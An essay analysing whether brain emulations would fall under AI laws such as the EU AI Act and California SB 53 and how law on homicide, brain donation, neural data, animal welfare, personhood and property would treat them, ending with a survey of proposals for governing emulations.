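The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties for AI models on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A model can also qualify if tests show that it matches the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

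California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold and has no alternative criterion. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its developer must publish a report on the model when releasing it, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

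New York has since rewritten its RAISE Act to match. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same threshold and nearly the same definitions. The version of Illinois's SB 315 that went through the legislature, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does too, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law closely follows the other two. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

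| Law | Computing used in training | Other ways to qualify | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Tested capability, or designation by the Commission | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | None | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | None | Starts 1 January 2027 |

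Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The state laws will therefore cover more and more synthetic AI, though they could still fail to cover a human emulation at all.

### Counting an emulation's operations

Copying and running a human brain takes a great deal of computing, but very little of it looks like training. Tracing the neurons in a scan takes about 10^24 operations with a cheap method and about 10^26 with an expensive one. Running the finished emulation at 10^18 FLOP/s for a year takes:

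10^18 FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

| Work | Operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing with a cheap method | about 10^24 | No | No |
| Tracing with an expensive method | about 10^26 | Yes | Borderline |
| Running for one year | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Changing the synapses during that year | 5 × 10^23 | No | No |

These comparisons matter only if the work counts as training, and on an ordinary reading most of it doesn't. Running an emulation is use, like answering questions with a finished language model. Tracing isn't training either, just as it isn't under the draft international agreement. Only adjusting the values that the scan did not reveal could count as training, and a team with a very good scan might have little to adjust.

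The EU's count is broader than this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities before release, including the operations used to generate private training data. Tracing contributes to everything an emulation can do, and it resembles generating data, so the Commission could reasonably include it. Whether an emulation exceeded the EU threshold could then depend on the software that traced it, even if its capabilities were the same. The method that uses more computing would put it at ten times the threshold, and the other would put it at a tenth.

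Like the draft agreement, the AI Act leaves unclear whether what an emulation learns while running would count toward the computing total. The Act's explanatory text refers to computing "prior to deployment", but under the guidelines, developers should also keep monitoring the total throughout a model's life. A running emulation would pass 10^25 operations after about 116 days if regulators counted every operation, or after nearly 19 years if they counted only the changes to its synapses.

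The state laws include later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies". An emulated lawyer changes her own synapses when she reads a new tax code, and it would be odd to call that a modification the developer applies.

Under EU rules, someone who modifies another developer's model normally takes on the developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. An emulation copied from a brain would have required almost no training computing, so on a literal reading even the smallest edit could trigger those duties.

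### Whether an emulation counts as AI

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an "AI system" under the AI Act as a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". An emulated accountant would run on a machine, work without step-by-step instructions and make decisions. It is less clear whether she would "infer" in the sense the Act requires. The Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) tie inference to the techniques used to build the system, and list machine learning and reasoning from encoded knowledge. An emulation's builders would mostly take measurements of a biological brain that had already done its learning.

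The same guidelines exclude physics simulations, such as weather models, even when machine learning estimates some of the values in their equations. An emulation has a similar structure, with established equations for neurons and values that software estimates from images. But the guidelines exclude such systems because they have limited ability to analyse patterns and adjust their own output. That reason would not apply to an emulated accountant, who would do both at work.

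A court would therefore probably treat an emulation as an AI system, especially since the European Commission's guidelines advise against applying the definition mechanically. The Commission accepts that even a biological system can count as "machine-based" if it provides computing capacity. But its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

The rules on systemic risk apply to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Article 3 describes training on large amounts of data as a possible feature of these models, so an untrained model could qualify. The Commission usually requires more than 10^23 training operations and the ability to produce language, images or video, but it allows exceptions for unusually general models below that level. A human emulation would be a good candidate for such an exception.

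Qualifying as a systemic risk would be harder, because a single emulation of an ordinary person might not match the most advanced AI models of its day. The Commission could still designate it as one. The number of parameters is one of the criteria, which would favour designating a model with 170 trillion synapses. The Act also exempts models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market, so the first human emulation could spend years in a laboratory without any of these duties applying.

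An emulation could more easily fall outside the American statutes. A foundation model must be "trained on a broad data set" as well as general and adaptable. Someone could argue that a human life is a broad data set and that education is training, but they would then have to express that training in computer operations. Thirty years of thinking comes to about 10^24 FLOP at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for matching the brain, or about 10^27 at the 10^18 FLOP/s of a detailed emulation, and nothing in the statutes indicates which figure to use. A court would more likely decide that a biological brain performs no floating-point operations.

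Other definitions leave further gaps:

- A "model weight" is a number that training adjusts, so stealing a file of measured synaptic strengths might not count as stealing model weights.
- New York and Illinois define a "person" in a way that leaves out government bodies, so a government's own emulation project would probably be exempt.
- A charity that spent billions of dollars but had little revenue would avoid the duties that apply only to large developers.
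- New York also exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update these definitions. It could suggest adding models whose parameters come from scanned brains, but the legislature would have to pass the change. The EU can act faster because the Commission can already designate a model by its abilities.

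If an emulated person counted as an AI system, she could be subject to a recall, which Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines as returning the system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. That is sensible for a faulty product, but an emulated accountant who had made some bad decisions could be left unconscious indefinitely, and the definition does not entitle her to a hearing.

### Scanning a living volunteer

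Scanning destroys the brain, so it would kill a living person. In most countries, the victim's consent is not a defence to homicide. Some places allow assisted dying, but only under strict conditions. In California, for example, the patient must have a terminal illness and must take the lethal drug themselves, so a healthy person who wanted to be emulated would not qualify.

Nectome, the brain-preservation company, once planned to rely on the California law. Antonio Regalado reported in MIT Technology Review in 2018 that the company wanted to connect terminally ill people to a heart-lung machine and pump in preservative while they were alive under general anaesthetic. It had consulted lawyers and believed this would be legal. But the plan seems a poor fit for the statute, because the preservative would cause death and an anaesthetised patient could not take it themselves.

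A defence lawyer might argue that the volunteer had survived as the emulation, which Chalmers calls the optimistic view of destructive uploading. On the pessimistic view, the procedure kills one person and creates another who resembles them. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate to undergo the procedure himself. A prosecutor would not need to settle which view is right, because there would be a dead body and no statute that recognised survival in a computer. The defence probably could not call the emulation as a witness unless the court already accepted it as a person.

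Waiting for a natural death avoids the homicide problem but makes good preservation harder. A volunteer might also need procedures while alive, such as recordings of neural activity or the gene treatment that would give each neuron a barcode. In the United States, federally funded research of this kind needs approval from an ethics board. The board could examine the risks of these procedures, but its rules protect living human subjects and would not obviously cover what later happened to a copy.

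### Donating a brain to be copied

Most American states have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, a model law from 2006. It lets people leave all or part of their body for transplantation, therapy, research or education. A research donation would cover preserving a brain and slicing it. Running an emulation of the brain to study epilepsy might also count as research, but renting the emulation out to do accounting work would not, at least on any ordinary meaning of the word.

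The laws that govern brain donation regulate tissue. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Human Tissue Act 2004 requires consent to use a dead person's tissue for research, but it applies to material that contains human cells, which a computer file does not. Much of the law that governed the donation could therefore stop applying once scanning has finished, which is when the uses that matter most to the donor become possible.

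Privacy law leaves a similar gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to the personal data of dead people, although member states can make their own rules. American research rules define a human subject as a living individual. The emulation might have rights over its own file, but only if the law first recognized it as a continuation of the donor.

Consent to donation therefore does not clearly include consent to being run, and it would be a stretch to find consent to being copied a thousand times. A better form would ask the donor separately about:

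- whether anyone may run the scan, and for what purposes
- how many copies may exist at once
- whether anyone may edit or sell them
- what should happen if a copy is in distress or wants to stop.

Even a perfect consent form couldn't let a dead donor withdraw, as a living research volunteer usually can. The emulation would bear the consequences of the decision but would not have signed the form. If its memories were intact, it would remember agreeing, which is some evidence of consent, but people change their minds about things they remember agreeing to.

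### Neural data and UNESCO's recommendation

Colorado and California extended their privacy laws in 2024 to cover neural data, mainly because companies had begun to sell headsets that record brain signals. Both states define neural data in terms of measured nervous-system activity. Data from a headset that detects whether its owner is concentrating fits this definition. A complete map of the owner's preserved brain shows structure rather than activity, so on a literal reading it might not fit, even though it could reveal far more. Recordings of brain activity made before death would fit more easily.

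The OECD's 2019 recommendation on neurotechnology used a better definition, which covers data on the structure of an identifiable person's brain as well as its functioning.

UNESCO's member states adopted a broader recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Under it, governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and require informed consent for the use of neurotechnology and neural data. These principles would support a ban on scanning someone's brain or questioning a stolen copy without their permission. But the recommendation is not binding and mainly concerns people with nervous systems. It does not settle whether an emulation has mental privacy of its own.

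### Emulated animals

Laboratories will face these questions with animals first. EU law protects live vertebrates, including young fish once they feed independently, and live cephalopods such as octopuses. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes mice and rats bred for research, though separate rules cover all vertebrates in NIH-funded research. Worms and flies have almost no protection under either system.

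A team would need approval to record a mouse's brain activity and kill the mouse for scanning. It could then run the emulated mouse through a painful experiment a million times without further approval, because the emulation is not a live animal.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes that researchers close this gap by assuming that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the animal it copies, and treating it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get the same care as a live mouse. Some of that care might be easier to provide, since an experimenter could block simulated pain without the side effects of a drug.

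One objection is that this rule could stop useful research on the basis of a guess. Fitting a mouse model might take a million short runs, most of them with a brain too broken to feel anything. If each run counted as a mouse, no committee would approve the project, and researchers might go back to using live animals. The rule could be less strict for models that plainly don't work than for ones that behave normally. That would reduce the burden, but a badly broken model might suffer without showing it.

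### Property, work and deletion

Under present law, an emulation would not be a legal person, so it could not own a house, sign a contract or sue an employer. Whoever lawfully held the file and the computer could run, pause or delete the emulation, subject to contracts and property law. If a thief deleted the last copy, prosecutors could probably charge the thief with a computer crime but not murder.

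The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has described a partial way around this. A person could set up an American limited liability company whose operating agreement required it to follow the decisions of a piece of software. An emulation could then in effect control the company, which could own property. Other scholars doubt that courts would allow such a company to continue without human members. The arrangement would also give the emulation little protection, because the owner of the computer could still switch it off.

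The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery and involuntary servitude, but it may not give an emulation the right to refuse work. In 2012 a federal court in California dismissed a case brought in the name of five captive orcas because the amendment protects only people. An emulation's lawyer would have a better argument, since the client would remember being human, but no precedent shows whether that would be enough.

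Several US states have tried to settle in advance whether AI can be a legal person. A 2022 Idaho law provides that AI, animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah went further in 2024 and barred its government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for AI.

None of these laws mentions emulated humans. An emulation could argue that it is not "artificial intelligence", because its intelligence came from a human brain. It could also argue that it was not asking for a grant of personhood, because it had been a person since birth. The second argument is more promising in Idaho, where the law refers to granting personhood, than in Utah, where the law also bars officials from recognising it. The donor's death certificate would count against both arguments.

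House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would declare all AI systems nonsentient. It defines AI to include software capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions, which describes an emulation fairly well.

An emulation's owner would want the law to classify it as AI if it asked for rights, but not if that made it subject to safety rules. Statutes can define AI differently, so the owner could win both arguments. Legislators could prevent this by explicitly addressing emulations in the law.

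Recognising emulations would create problems over property too. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave who is scanned without harm, so that a biological and a digital Dave both exist. He thinks it natural that the digital Dave has some rights but no claim on Dave's possessions. If scanning had killed the biological Dave, the digital one would have a much stronger claim, but so would every other copy. A court that accepted all of them as Dave would have to divide his property among them, however many there were.

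### Proposals for governing emulations

In his 2014 paper, Sandberg also worries that the first human emulations might be confused or in pain, and unable to explain what was wrong. Death would change too, because stopping an emulation need not destroy it. This suggests a rule that operators may pause a failed emulation but not delete it, in the hope that someone can repair it later. At the earlier estimate of $70,000 a month to store one emulation, keeping a thousand failed attempts would cost $70 million a month. Saving only the differences from the original scan would be much cheaper.

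In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2013) concentrate on war, crime and sudden upheaval. They conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because computers would still be slower and its effects would be more gradual. They also think much depends on computer security. If owners can protect their machines, emulation looks fairly safe, and open research would make it safer still. But if attackers can easily steal computing time, a hostile group could run large numbers of emulations on other people's hardware.

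Eckersley and Sandberg's case for speed was stronger in 2013. AI companies have since built enough hardware to run hundreds of detailed emulations, so computing may stop being scarce before anyone scans a human brain. Better computer security would also not stop AI developers from using openly published research to build partial emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg support openness only tentatively.

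Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask what happens to democratic rights when minds can be copied. If emulations could vote, copy themselves freely and claim public support, a candidate could make 200,000 copies before an election, and taxpayers would have to pay for their computing. A government would have to restrict at least one of the three. It could limit copying, delay a new copy's right to vote, or require whoever makes a copy to pay for its upkeep.

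Many people would find such limits on reproduction intolerable if they applied to humans. The reply is that no human can have 200,000 adult children in a week. A harder objection to answer is that a delay in voting rights could become permanent, because existing voters would decide when to end it.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of AI systems that might have moral status, so that a later, better-informed society could compensate them. This would suit emulations well, because that society could wake a saved copy and ask what it wanted. But a promise of future compensation might make present mistreatment easier to excuse, and nobody can bind a future government to keep that promise.

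*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) examines how the arrival of superintelligence should change the priorities of people who already disagree, without arguing for one political philosophy. In its notation, someone who now gives an aim the weight X should give it the weight f_Y(X) under new circumstances Y. A socialist and a libertarian could start with different values of X and still both have reason to move in the same direction. The paper calls this a "vector field", after the mathematical term for a set of arrows showing which way to move from each point.

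They group the resulting aims under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency includes avoiding disasters caused by failures to cooperate. In one of their examples, a country that protected digital workers from exploitation might lose business to countries that didn't, because rules such as required rest would make emulated work more expensive. Population covers the mistreatment of digital minds and the need to coordinate decisions about how many to create. On this view, even people who normally dislike international labour rules should want them more in a world with emulations.

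Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that turning these aims into concrete policies needs further work. The aims can also conflict. People near the end of their lives may want superintelligence soon enough to save them, while the aim of avoiding catastrophe favours caution, and under this method each person must weigh the two. The method also doesn't specify how far to pursue each aim. Two countries could both accept that emulations need more protection, yet one could require one hour of rest a day and the other twelve, while both compete for the same employers.
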